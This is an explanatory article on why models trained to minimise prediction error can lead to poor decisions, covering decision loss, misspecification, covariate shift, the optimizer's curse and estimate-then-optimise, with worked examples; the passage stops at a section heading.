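# Why models trained to minimise prediction error can make poor decisions

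## What it means to train a model on one measure and judge it by another

A predictive model is a function that uses the facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's demand for a product, the travel time on a road, or the rating a person would give a piece of text. Training adjusts the model to bring its estimates on past cases as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. A second procedure, called the optimiser, often then uses the estimates to choose an action, such as how much stock to order, which road to drive, or which text to show. The people affected judge that action by the gains or losses it brings, which the training measure does not include.

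Better estimates usually lead to better actions, but not always. In operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation, making a prediction and then using it to choose an action is called "predict-then-optimise". Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, credits work in that field with showing that prediction error and decision error are not the same. AI systems often have the same two-stage structure. A robot's planner may use a world model to search for actions. The world model is trained to predict the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. Developers train language models to score highly with a reward model, which is itself trained on human or machine judgements of outputs.

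### From data to action

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, sets out the arrangement as a chain:

features x → prediction h(x) → action → cost

For a commuter, x might be the weather and h(x) the predicted cost of each road. The action would be taking the road with the lowest predicted cost, and the cost would be the actual cost of driving that road.

The measurable error that training makes small is the proxy loss. For mean squared error, with n past cases that have features xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the formula is

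proxy loss = (1/n) × Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Models that output probabilities usually have log loss instead: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Neither formula mentions the action or its cost. Those enter only in the decision loss,

decision loss = C(a) − C(b)

where C gives the true cost, a is the action that the optimiser picks with the model's help, and b is the best action available. Regret is the average decision loss over the cases that arise.

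Liu compares the driver's choice with the best choice in hindsight, so when costs are random, even a perfect model incurs some loss. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare it with the action that has the lowest expected cost. In the linear problems that Liu studies, the hindsight loss is larger by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so both measures rank models in the same order. The expected-cost measure is easier to work with.

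Training can only select a function from a model class, such as all straight lines or all settings of one neural network. The richness of that class is its capacity. Elmachtoub and colleagues call a class well specified if one of its members equals the truth, and misspecified otherwise. They use the term estimate-then-optimise for the ordinary procedure, in which an analyst fits the model by minimising a proxy loss and then takes the action that is best according to the model.

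A trained model can fall short of the truth because the data were too few or because the class was too poor, and a standard formula in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) separates the two. Write L for the proxy loss on fresh cases:

L(trained model) − L(truth) = [L(trained model) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(truth)]

The bracket that compares the trained model with the best in its class is the estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The bracket that compares the best in class with the truth is the approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. Enlarging the class tends to lower the approximation error but raise the estimation error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) still splits the excess error this way. But every term in the formula is an average of the proxy loss, so even an exact figure for the approximation error would not show which cases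 the model gets wrong or how much harm those mistakes would do.

### Two roads

In Liu's opening example, a driver chooses between two roads. The first has a fixed cost of 1. The second has a random cost that depends on a feature x, which runs from 0 to 8 and might describe the weather. The second road has the higher cost when x is below about 1 and the lower cost above that, so the driver should switch roads at about x = 1. However, a straight line fitted to the second road's past costs by least squares doesn't reach 1 until near x = 4. A driver who relies on that line takes the first road when x is between 1 and 4, even though the second has a lower cost. Liu also draws a line that fits the data much worse but reaches 1 at about x = 1, and it leads to near-optimal decisions.

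A made-up example shows why the better line crosses so far out. Suppose that x is spread evenly from 0 to 8, and that the uncertain road costs 4.5 when x is below 1 and 0.5 when x is above 1. Its average cost is then 1. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, here x = 4 and cost 1, so it crosses at 4, three units away from the only place where the decision changes. Its mean squared error is about 1.18. A driver who follows it chooses wrongly on three-eighths of all trips and loses 0.5 each time, for an average regret of about 0.19. The best-fitting line that crosses at x = 1 has a higher mean squared error, about 1.54, but zero regret.

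More data would not help this driver. No straight line can match a cost that drops suddenly at x = 1, so the model class is misspecified, and least squares would still return the line that crosses at 4 even with unlimited records. The good line is also wrong almost everywhere, but it is always on the correct side of 1, which is enough to choose between two roads. Liu states the general point that a perfect prediction guarantees zero decision loss but is not required for it.

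### When small errors are harmless

None of this makes accuracy useless. If a model is nearly right about every action, the optimiser cannot go far wrong. Let Ĉ(a) be the model's estimate of the cost of action a, and suppose that every estimate lies within e of the true cost C(a). The optimiser picks the action a with the lowest estimate, while the truly best action is b. Then

C(a) ≤ Ĉ(a) + e ≤ Ĉ(b) + e ≤ C(b) + 2e

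The first and last steps follow from the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the optimiser chose a over b based on the estimates. The decision loss is therefore at most 2e. It approaches 2e only when the model overestimates the cost of the best action and underestimates the cost of another, each by about e. If the best action's cost is lower than every other action's by more than 2e, the optimiser will always choose it.

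Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove a version of the bound for long sequences of decisions, building on a result they credit to Dimitri Bertsekas. Here the model estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. The loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). For a single choice, γ is 0 and the bound is again 2e, but when γ is 0.99 the bound is 200e. Van de Poll (2026), in *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity*, covers imperfect search. If the optimiser stops within δ of the best estimated value, the loss is at most 2e + δ.

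The guarantee requires the error to be small for every action, but training only makes the average error over past data small. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a learning architecture with memory, proves the 2e bound for a single choice and then warns that the average error on data held back from training does not establish the bound's premise. van de Poll gives the same warning about untried organisational changes. In the made-up road example, the root mean squared error is about 1.1, but the least-squares line is wrong by about 2.5 just below x = 1.

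Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show how wide the gap between average and worst error can become. Their construction uses just two models. Suppose the first is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, while the second is exactly right on 99 per cent of the training data and wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1 per cent. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025, so a slight change in the second model's favour makes least squares choose it, even with unlimited data. If all later use falls in that 1 per cent, its squared error is a hundred times the first model's. Amortila and colleagues let an adversary choose where the later cases fall, but even without an adversary, an optimiser can move a system into situations that were rare in the training data.

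Average error puts some limit on regret. Liu proves that in linear problems the decision loss never exceeds the prediction error multiplied by the size of the set of possible actions. Averaging this bound over cases limits regret, provided that future cases resemble past ones and that the error includes predictions for every possible action. Many organisations can't meet the second condition because they record only the results of the actions they took. Even when both conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to rank two models, as the driver's two lines show.

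### Which model training settles on when none is right

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives the standard account of what maximum likelihood converges to when the class does not contain the truth. Maximum likelihood picks the model under which the observed data are most probable. This is the same as minimising log loss, and also the same as minimising squared error if the model assumes bell-shaped noise of constant spread. As the data grow, the method converges to the member of the class closest to the truth in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Statisticians call this member pseudo-true, though "best-fitting model" is a plainer name.

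Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. Let g be the true distribution and f a model. The KL divergence from f to g is the average of log(g/f) over outcomes drawn from g. It is never negative, and it is zero only when f equals g. Rearranging the definition gives

average of log f = average of log g − KL divergence

Maximum likelihood maximises the left-hand side. The average of log g does not depend on the model, so the left-hand side can rise only if the divergence falls.

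"Closest" here is measured by an average that weights outcomes by how often they occur, so a mismatch in a rare region counts for little, however much it might harm someone who acts there. White noted that the limit is well defined but may or may not give correct values for the particular quantities an analyst cares about. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) extends the result to decisions. As data accumulate under misspecification, the regret of estimate-then-optimise tends to a fixed number, the expected cost of acting on the best-fitting model minus the expected cost of the best action. That number can be zero, since a wrong model may still lead to the right action, but if it is positive, more data will not lower it.

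The best-fitting model also depends on where the data fall, unless the model has the right form. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show that when a straight line is fitted to a curve, cases gathered at one end give a different slope from cases gathered at the other. They imagine a study of income and education in which the same curve holds for men and women, but the two groups differ in their levels of education. An analyst who fits a line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that education affects men's and women's incomes differently, when the slopes differ only because the groups' education levels do. A line can also look almost well specified over a narrow range of data and be grossly wrong over a wide one, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out.

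The driver can make better decisions with the same fitting method by changing only the data. Liu recommends collecting data between x = 0 and x = 2, near the point where the decision changes, rather than over the whole range. With the made-up costs, a least-squares line fitted to evenly spread data from x = 0 to x = 2 crosses 1 at x = 1.5 instead of x = 4. Its predictions over the full range from 0 to 8 are poor, with a mean squared error of about 95 and a predicted cost of −18.5 at x = 8. But its regret over that range is about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the line that fits the full range best.

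### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A complaint that a model "optimised the wrong thing" can refer to any of three faults, each of which could affect a newspaper seller. Suppose demand is spread evenly between 90 and 110 copies a day. Each copy costs the seller 1, unsold copies are worthless, and each missed sale costs 10. According to Liu, the best order in this classic problem is the quantity that demand stays below with probability (p − c)/p, where c is the unit cost and p is the penalty for a missed sale. Here that probability is 0.9, so the best order is 108 copies, at an expected cost of 109.

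The loss function may target the wrong summary of the future. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), squared error is the right score for a forecast of the mean and absolute error for a forecast of the median, while the absolute percentage error common in business favours forecasts that are far too low. A seller with a perfect forecast of mean demand orders 100 copies and has an expected cost of 125, a regret of 16. Improving the forecast of the mean can't reduce this regret, because the best order depends on a high quantile of demand. According to Liu, in some problems with several products, no single-number forecast of each product's demand leads to the best order, and the seller would need the whole distribution.

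Alternatively, the model class may be unable to represent the truth. Suppose the seller fits an exponential distribution, a one-parameter curve with a long tail. As the Stanford notes show, maximum likelihood then matches the average of the data, so the fitted curve has the correct mean of 100. But its 90 per cent point is about 230 copies, and ordering that many gives a regret of about 121. The same problem arises in the two-road example. A driver who minimises expected cost needs only the mean cost of each road, so squared error targets the right summary, and the poor decisions come entirely from restricting the model to a straight line.

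The recorded target can also differ from the quantity that matters for the decision. The seller needs to know demand, but the books record sales, which cannot exceed the stock on hand. After a long spell of ordering 95 copies, the books show 95 sales on three days out of four and fewer on the rest. A model that targets the right quantile and describes these sales perfectly puts the 90 per cent point at 95. The seller orders 95 again, at a regret of about 42, and the next day's recorded sales cannot exceed 95 either. A richer model class would fix the exponential seller's mistake but not this one, because the current class already contains the true distribution of sales.

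Researchers have responded to these gaps in four main ways. Some would first make predictions accurate, through better data, richer models and the right summary, and then pass the result to an optimiser. Others favour decision-aware training, which fits the model according to the quality of the decisions it leads to, so that its unavoidable errors do little harm to those decisions. A third group would limit how far anyone optimises the proxy, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or programs optimise the measure. A fourth group questions whether the goal can be learned from the data at all. If it cannot, fitting the same data more closely would not help.

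## How a model with low average error comes to recommend a bad decision

A model with low average error can still lead to a bad decision for at least four reasons. It may predict a different quantity from the one the decision depends on. Its errors may fall in cases that were rare in the training data but become common in use. The optimiser may select the cases that the model gets most wrong. And when many options have noisy estimates, the value of the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated. Only this last problem fades as more data are collected.

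### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

A shop has to order stock before it knows what demand will be. If w is the order and D the demand, Liu writes the cost for one product as

cost = o × max(w − D, 0) + b × max(D − w, 0)

where o is the cost of each unsold unit and b the cost of each unit of unmet demand. The newspaper seller faced the same problem with o = 1 and b = 9, because a missed sale cost 10 but saved the 1 that the extra copy would have cost.

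The best order follows from asking what one more unit would do. It adds o to the cost if demand turns out below w, and it saves b if demand turns out above w. The two effects balance when demand falls below w with probability b/(o + b), which is 0.9 here. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is the 90th percentile, about 125.6 units. The expected cost of an order of 100 + 20z units is

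20 × [o × z + (o + b) × (φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)))]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Ordering the mean (z = 0) costs about 79.8, and ordering the 90th percentile (z = 1.28) costs about 35.1. The shop that orders the mean therefore has a regret of about 44.7, although its forecast of the mean is exactly right.

A more complex model trained on squared error would not help this shop, because it would still predict 100. Better information would help somewhat. If data on weather and season cut the remaining standard deviation from 20 to 10, ordering the improved forecast of the mean would cost about 39.9 on average. Ordering the right percentile without the new data would cost less, at 35.1.

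An analyst can easily fix this by using the stock cost itself as the training loss, which makes the model predict the 90th percentile, or by estimating the whole distribution of demand and reading the percentile off it. Even a poor estimate of the spread helps. A shop that wrongly believes the standard deviation is 10 will order about 112.8 units at an expected cost of about 44.4, which avoids most of the regret of ordering the mean.

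Forecasting the mean was enough for the driver choosing between two roads, but Liu points out that it fails when the cost is a nonlinear function of the unknown quantity, as it is when deciding how much stock to hold or when an investor wants to limit the variance of a portfolio. It also fails when the uncertainty affects which actions are possible. For example, a delivery plan that fits a depot's average capacity may be impossible to carry out on many days.

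### Errors placed where data are rare

A model can predict the right quantity and still make large errors in the cases that matter for a decision. Amortila and colleagues study one way this happens, which they call misspecification amplification. They suppose that the model class doesn't contain the true function but does contain a model that is within e of it in every case. That model's squared error is at most e², whatever cases arise later. But least squares may choose a different model, whose error in use is far larger.

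How much larger depends on how far the cases in use differ from the training cases. Let C be an upper limit on the density ratio, which says how many times more common a case is in use than it was in training. Then, for the model that least squares chooses with unlimited data,

squared error in use ≤ C × squared error in training ≤ C × e²

The first step holds because no case's weight grows by more than a factor of C. The second holds because the model chosen by least squares does at least as well on the training cases as the uniformly good model. With e = 0.1 and C = 25, the uniformly good model has a squared error of at most 0.01 in use, while the chosen model's may reach 0.25.

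The two-model construction described earlier shows that this limit can be reached. The bad model is wrong by √C × e on a fraction 1/C of the training data and exactly right on the rest. Its training error is (1/C) × C × e² = e², the same as that of a model that is wrong by e everywhere. With the numbers above, it is wrong by 0.5 on 4 per cent of the data, so its squared error is 0.25 if all later cases come from that 4 per cent. The proof requires √C × e to be at most 1/2, and here it is exactly 1/2.

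Suppose, for example, that in the rare cases a risky option is worth 0.2 and a safe one is worth 0.4. The bad model may value the risky option at 0.7, so the optimiser chooses it and each time gets 0.2 less than the safe option would have given. The uniformly good model would value the risky option at 0.3 at most, so the optimiser would choose the safe one. Averaged over the original mix of cases, the bad model's shortfall would be only 0.008, which is easy to overlook.

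If the class contained the truth, e would be zero and enough data would remove the problem. A shift in the cases would still slow learning because, as Amortila and colleagues explain, it divides the effective number of records by C. For example, 10,000 records would be worth about 400 if C were 25.

An analyst who knows which cases will arise can give more weight to the training records that resemble them, but a few records with very large weights may then dominate the fit. In the simulations of *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), weighted least squares did poorly under the stronger shift for this reason, and ordinary least squares remained competitive when the data were few and noisy. The paper's preferred method averages models that apply the weighting to different degrees.

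Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, a method that needs no knowledge of the later cases. It compares each model in the class with every rival, using only the records where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, set at 3e or more. For each rival, it sums the model's squared error minus the rival's over those records. The model's score is the largest of these sums, and the method returns the model with the lowest score.

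In the example with e = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. The two models differ by only 0.1 on the common 96 per cent of records, so the method ignores those records, even though the bad model is exactly right on them. On the other 4 per cent, the models differ by at least 0.4, so the method compares their errors there. The bad model has a squared error of 0.25 and the uniformly good model has 0.01, so the method returns the uniformly good model.

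With unlimited data, the method's squared error in use is at most 17e², whatever the value of C. For e = 0.1, this bound is 0.17, only modestly better than the 0.25 possible with least squares. The benefit is much greater when the model is good and the shift is large. With e = 0.01 and C = 2,500, least squares may have a squared error of 0.25, but the new method's is at most 0.0017. Accepting slower learning from finite data can lower the factor from 17 to 10.

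They also extend the result to reinforcement learning from a fixed log of past decisions. The misspecification term in the regret bound is proportional to e√C/(1 − γ) for the standard method and to e/(1 − γ) for theirs, where γ is the discount factor. For now this mainly proves that amplification is avoidable in principle, because the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable. The proof also requires the class to contain a model that is accurate everywhere. If the best model is accurate only on average, no method that must return a member of the class can avoid amplification, since that model may be the only member.

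### The optimiser moves to the error

The shift in cases analysed above had an outside cause, but an optimiser can cause the same shift by choosing an action that was rare in the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a noise-free example.

A decision-maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak at t₀, and then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. Let the peak be an outcome of 1 at t₀ = 0.99. The past treatments cover the range evenly and at random, the data are unlimited, and the analyst fits a line through the origin, outcome = βt. Least squares gives

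β = average of (t × outcome) / average of t² = [(1 + t₀)/6] / (1/3) = (1 + t₀)/2 = 0.995

The average squared outcome is 1/3, wherever the peak lies. The mean squared error of the fitted line is therefore

1/3 − β²/3 = ε(4 − ε)/12 ≈ 0.0033, where ε = 1 − t₀ = 0.01

This model is excellent by the usual standards and accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in outcomes. But the line rises over the whole range of t, so the optimiser picks t = 1, where the model predicts an outcome of 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. The best treatment, t = 0.99, would have given an outcome of 1.

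About 98 per cent of the total squared error comes from the last 1 per cent of treatments. Up to t = 0.99, the line is never wrong by more than about 0.015. Moving the peak closer to 1 makes the model more accurate but does not improve the decision. With the peak at 0.999, the mean squared error falls to about 0.0003 and the predicted outcome rises to 0.9995, but the true outcome is still 0. So no accuracy requirement short of zero error would rule out this failure. The bound based on C does not rule it out either, because the optimiser puts all later cases at a single point, so the density ratio has no finite bound.

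Decision-aware training cannot help with this model class because there is no better line to find. Every line with a positive slope leads to choosing t = 1, and every line with a negative slope leads to choosing t = 0, where the outcome is also 0. A flat line predicts the same outcome for every treatment, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. In the two-road example, by contrast, the class contained a line that led to good decisions.

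Suppose that the analyst may fit any parabola, a slightly richer class of models. A parabola that peaks at t = 0.99 leads to the best treatment, so decision-aware training now has a good model to find. But the parabola with the lowest squared error still rises all the way to t = 1 and leads to an outcome of 0.

An obvious objection is that real outcomes seldom collapse after a tiny change in treatment. Bastani and colleagues concede this and explain that they needed the sudden drop only because their example has a single input. With many inputs, a simple model will overrate some combinations of person and treatment and underrate others. The relevant quantity is

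predicted value of a policy − its true value = average prediction error over the actions it chooses

Prediction errors can cancel out across the data but not across the chosen actions. Suppose all of a shop's discount offers are equally good, but for each customer a model overrates half of them by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1. The average error is zero, but an optimiser will choose an overrated offer for every customer, so the predicted gain will always be 0.1 too high. Bastani and colleagues also report large false gains in a simulation of refugee placement.

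A model can recommend a bad decision even when its class is rich enough to contain the truth. Analysts usually regularise such models, penalising complicated or extreme fits so that the model does not follow noise. Where data are sparse, the penalty pulls predictions towards zero. If a treatment is harmful but rare in the records, a regularised model may predict much less harm than the treatment causes, and the optimiser may choose that treatment. Bastani and colleagues construct such a case with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

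### The best of many noisy estimates

Selection can mislead even when each estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the main argument of the 2006 article in which James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the optimizer's curse. Let μ be the true value of an option and V its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is too high or too low on average. A decision-maker picks the option with the highest V. The chosen option's V is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its μ is no higher than the best option's. It follows that

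V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. Smith and Winkler call this average gap between the predicted and actual result the expected disappointment.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. If all n options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, it equals the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. This average is 0.85 for 3 options and 1.54 for 10. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to computing such averages, gives 2.51 for 100 options and about 6.4 for ten billion. The growth is slow, but when an optimiser searches a very large set, its best-looking option can still be overrated by several standard deviations on average.

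Errors that the estimates share do less harm. Ben-Haim gives Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the higher estimate overstates the value on average. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the errors average out to zero. Similarly, analysts who use one oil price for every drilling plan may overvalue or undervalue all the plans together without favouring any of them.

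A decision-maker can be disappointed by an option without having reason to regret choosing it. If 100 options are equally good, choosing any of them is harmless, even though the highest estimate is 2.51 too high on average. The harm comes when someone uses that inflated estimate to decide whether to act at all. Suppose that none of the 100 options produces any benefit and that adopting one causes a loss of 1. The highest estimated benefit will usually be well above 1, so a decision-maker who believes it will adopt that option and lose 1.

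Noise also makes people choose the wrong option when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values were equally spaced and whose estimates had a standard deviation of 1. The original article understated the disappointment in these cases because of an error in the simulation. For a gap of 1 between true values, for instance, *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

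| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the gap is 1, the decision-maker picks a worse option 27 per cent of the time and loses at least 1 each time this happens, so the regret is at least 0.27.

Fitting a decision rule to data involves the same kind of selection. The rule with the lowest average loss on the sample tends to look better than it is. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, relate this bias to overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data, and derive a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it. In a problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the plain sample average understated the true loss of the portfolios, and the corrected figure was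 accurate enough to identify the best setting of the method.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate with a definite amount of scepticism. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how the true values of such options vary. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate has normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average true value given the estimate is

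shrunk estimate = m + [s²/(s² + σ²)] × (V − m)

The noisier the estimate, the more the formula pulls it towards m.

Suppose there are 100 options, m is 0, and s and σ are both 1. The highest raw estimate averages about 3.55, but the true value of that option averages about 1.77. The formula halves every estimate, so the winner's shrunk estimate also averages about 1.77 and the expected disappointment is zero. This works because the shrunk estimate is the average true value of options with that raw estimate, and choosing an option by its estimate adds no information that could lower that average.

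Shrinking does not reduce the regret in this example, because halving all the estimates leaves their order unchanged. The best of the 100 options is worth 2.51 on average, and the decision-maker loses about 0.73 with either set of estimates. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the same distinction for online experiments, where regret depends only on which treatment the firm selects, not on the estimate it reports. In their simulations, picking the treatment with the highest raw average was the best way to limit regret, while the best correction of the winner's estimate depended on how much the treatments differed. Some corrections also made the estimates more variable, so a firm might no longer be able to tell whether the winner was better than its existing version.

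Shrinking can improve the choice itself when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option A's estimate of 2, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, shrinks to 1.6. Option B's estimate of 3, with a noise standard deviation of 2, shrinks to 0.6. The decision-maker should therefore choose A, although the raw estimates favour B. A model's estimates are often noisiest where it had the fewest data, and an optimiser that ignores differences in noise will tend to choose options there.

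All this depends on the prior. If an analyst assumes that s is 1 when the 100 options are in fact equally good, the formula removes only half of the exaggeration, and the winner's estimate is still about 1.25 too high. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior should come from. When there are many similar past cases, an analyst can estimate it from them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a model of this kind for experiments, which has a common prior mean but lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments.

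Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't need a prior for how good such options usually are. Instead, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable outcome and chooses the option whose prediction could be off by the most, in units of that option's own noise, while the outcome still met that minimum. With a minimum of 1, option A can withstand an error of (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2 units and option B (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit, so A is again the choice. With a minimum of 1.9, A can withstand 0.2 units and B 0.55, so the choice is B.

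## The case for predicting accurately first and optimising second

Supporters of estimate-then-optimise blame most of the bad decisions described so far on poor forecasts. They would work out which quantity the decision depends on, predict it as accurately as possible with ordinary statistical tools, and keep the decision out of training.

### When average costs are enough

In many planning problems the total cost is a sum. A route costs the sum of what its roads cost, for example. Such objectives are called linear. If wⱼ is the amount of item j in the plan and cⱼ is its uncertain cost, then among cases with the same features

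average of (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …) = (average of c₁) × w₁ + (average of c₂) × w₂ + …

The right-hand side contains only average costs. As Liu explains, the distribution of costs affects the best plan only through its conditional mean, which is the average cost given the features. A planner who knows this mean doesn't need to know how widely costs vary or whether jams on two roads tend to coincide.

Squared error targets the average cost. Suppose one road always costs 6, while another costs 4 on nine days in ten and 50 on the tenth. The second road costs 8.6 on average, so a driver who wants the lowest expected cost should take the first. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, note that absolute error targets the median instead. The second road's median cost is 4, so a driver who relied on the median would take it and spend an average of 2.6 more per trip.

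The result also holds when decisions must be in whole units, such as which items to pack, as long as the constraints are known. It fails if the planner can postpone some choices until the costs are known, because the value of waiting depends on how much the costs vary.

Some nonlinear problems can be made linear. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) point out in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that when there are finitely many actions, a model can predict the expected cost of each action instead of the underlying quantity. The newspaper seller could predict the cost of each order from 90 to 110 copies and choose the lowest. With very many actions, however, they think it may be more practical to train the decision rule directly.

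### Errors matter only near a tie

A perfect forecast of average costs gives perfect decisions, but we also need to know how quickly decisions improve as data accumulate. Hu and colleagues found that, when the model class contains the true average costs, estimate-then-optimise can reduce regret much faster than a form of decision-aware training that picks the model whose actions would have cost least on past data.

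The argument builds on the earlier 2e bound, which holds when every predicted cost is within e of the truth. A mistake then costs at most 2e, and it can happen only where the gap in expected cost between the best action and the next best is at most 2e. Therefore

regret ≤ 2e × (probability that the gap is at most 2e)

Suppose the gap is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With e = 0.05, the optimiser can go wrong in at most a tenth of cases and loses at most 0.1 in each, so average regret is at most 0.01. Halving the error would divide this limit by four.

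*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) derives an exact formula for regret when prediction errors are small. If the costs vary smoothly across cases, regret is proportional to the square of the error. The constant depends only on the boundaries where the best action changes: how often cases fall near them, how far the error pushes predictions across them, and how much the two actions differ. In simulations with three differently shaped sets of possible actions, regret grew as the error to the power of 1.98 to 2.02, although the pattern weakened as errors became larger. The formula can also help identify where extra accuracy is most useful. In a battery-trading problem, using it to allocate a fixed number of simulated price scenarios cut regret by 30.8 per cent compared with an even split.

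Hu and colleagues use a number α to describe how rare near-ties are, assuming that the probability of a gap between 0 and δ is at most proportional to δ to the power α. If α is 0, this assumption doesn't limit how common near-ties can be. α is typically 1 when average costs are a linear function of smoothly spread features, and it can be arbitrarily large if the gap never falls below some fixed positive level. A well-behaved regression on n records has errors of about 1/√n, so the reasoning above gives a regret of about (1/√n) to the power 1 + α.

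| Rarity of near-ties | Estimate-then-optimise | Training on decision cost |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| α = 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) |
| α = 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) |
| Any α | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) |

These are upper limits on regret, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. When α is 1, a hundred times as much data divides the limit by 100 for estimate-then-optimise but by only about 22 for training on decision cost. Hu and colleagues also prove that a method that assumes only that its class contains the best decision rule cannot guarantee a faster rate than the one in the right-hand column. The limit for estimate-then-optimise shrinks faster because the method makes a stronger assumption, that the model class contains the true average costs.

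The theorem also requires that the records show all the costs, including those of roads not taken, and that future cases resemble past ones. Finally, the squared error in any single case must be at most a fixed multiple of the average squared error. This limits how far errors can concentrate in rare cases, as they did in the problem that Amortila and colleagues analysed. Hu and colleagues show that this last condition generally holds for linear models and decision trees.

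### Why the decision loss uses less of the data

A small example from Hu and colleagues shows where the difference in speed comes from. An activity has an average cost of x per unit, where x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise in observed costs has a standard deviation of 1. The decision-maker picks a level of activity between −1 and 1, so the best level is 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive. Every model in the class predicts a cost of x − θ for some θ, so the chosen level switches from 1 to −1 at x = θ instead of x = 0. The regret is θ²/2.

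Least squares uses every record to estimate θ, because a cost observed at x = 0.9 is as informative about θ as one observed at x = 0.01. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the average regret is 1/(2n).

Training on decision cost gets less information from the same records. Switching at θ and switching at 0 lead to the same action except when x lies between the two, so only records in that interval help to choose between them. With 1,000 records and θ = 0.2, about 100 fall in the interval. Switching at 0 truly saves 0.02 per case, but the estimated saving has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the data barely distinguish the two rules. Least squares would locate the switch to within about 0.03 using the same records. In general, the saving θ²/2 equals the standard deviation of its estimate, about √(2θ/n), when θ is 2/n^(1/3). Regret therefore shrinks like n^(−2/3), as in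 the table. Hu and colleagues simulated the example 500 times at each of a range of sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell as n^(−1.02) with least squares and as n^(−0.67) with training on decision cost.

The difference remains even without noise. Least squares then finds θ exactly from a single record, while training on decision cost only narrows the switch to the interval between the two records nearest to 0 on either side. Always choosing the lower end of that interval gives an average regret of about 0.03 with ten records.

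The general reason, according to Liu, is that many different predictions lead to the same action, so the decision loss filters out much of the information in the data. For instance, doubling every predicted cost leaves the decision loss unchanged. Records far from a tie are useful to least squares only because the model class links the costs there to the costs near the tie. That link is correct in the example above, but it was wrong in the two-road example, where the same kind of distant record moved the driver's switching point from 1 to 4.

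The advantage extends to nonlinear costs. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* shows that, with a well-specified class and enough data, estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than integrated estimation-optimisation to exceed any given level of regret. Here both methods' regret shrinks like 1/n, and only the constant differs. Regret is roughly quadratic in the errors in the model's parameters, and when data are plentiful, maximum likelihood makes those errors as small as any standard method can.

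Suppose the shop with normally distributed demand knows the standard deviation is 20 but must estimate the mean from 100 past days. Estimate-then-optimise takes the sample mean and adds 25.6 units, which gives a regret of about 0.18. Training on the stock cost amounts to ordering the 90th percentile of past demands, which gives a regret of about 0.51. It therefore needs roughly 2.9 times as many records to do equally well. If the shop must estimate the standard deviation too, the ratio falls to about 1.6. When demand is far enough from normal, training on the stock cost does better.

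### A test on a grid of roads

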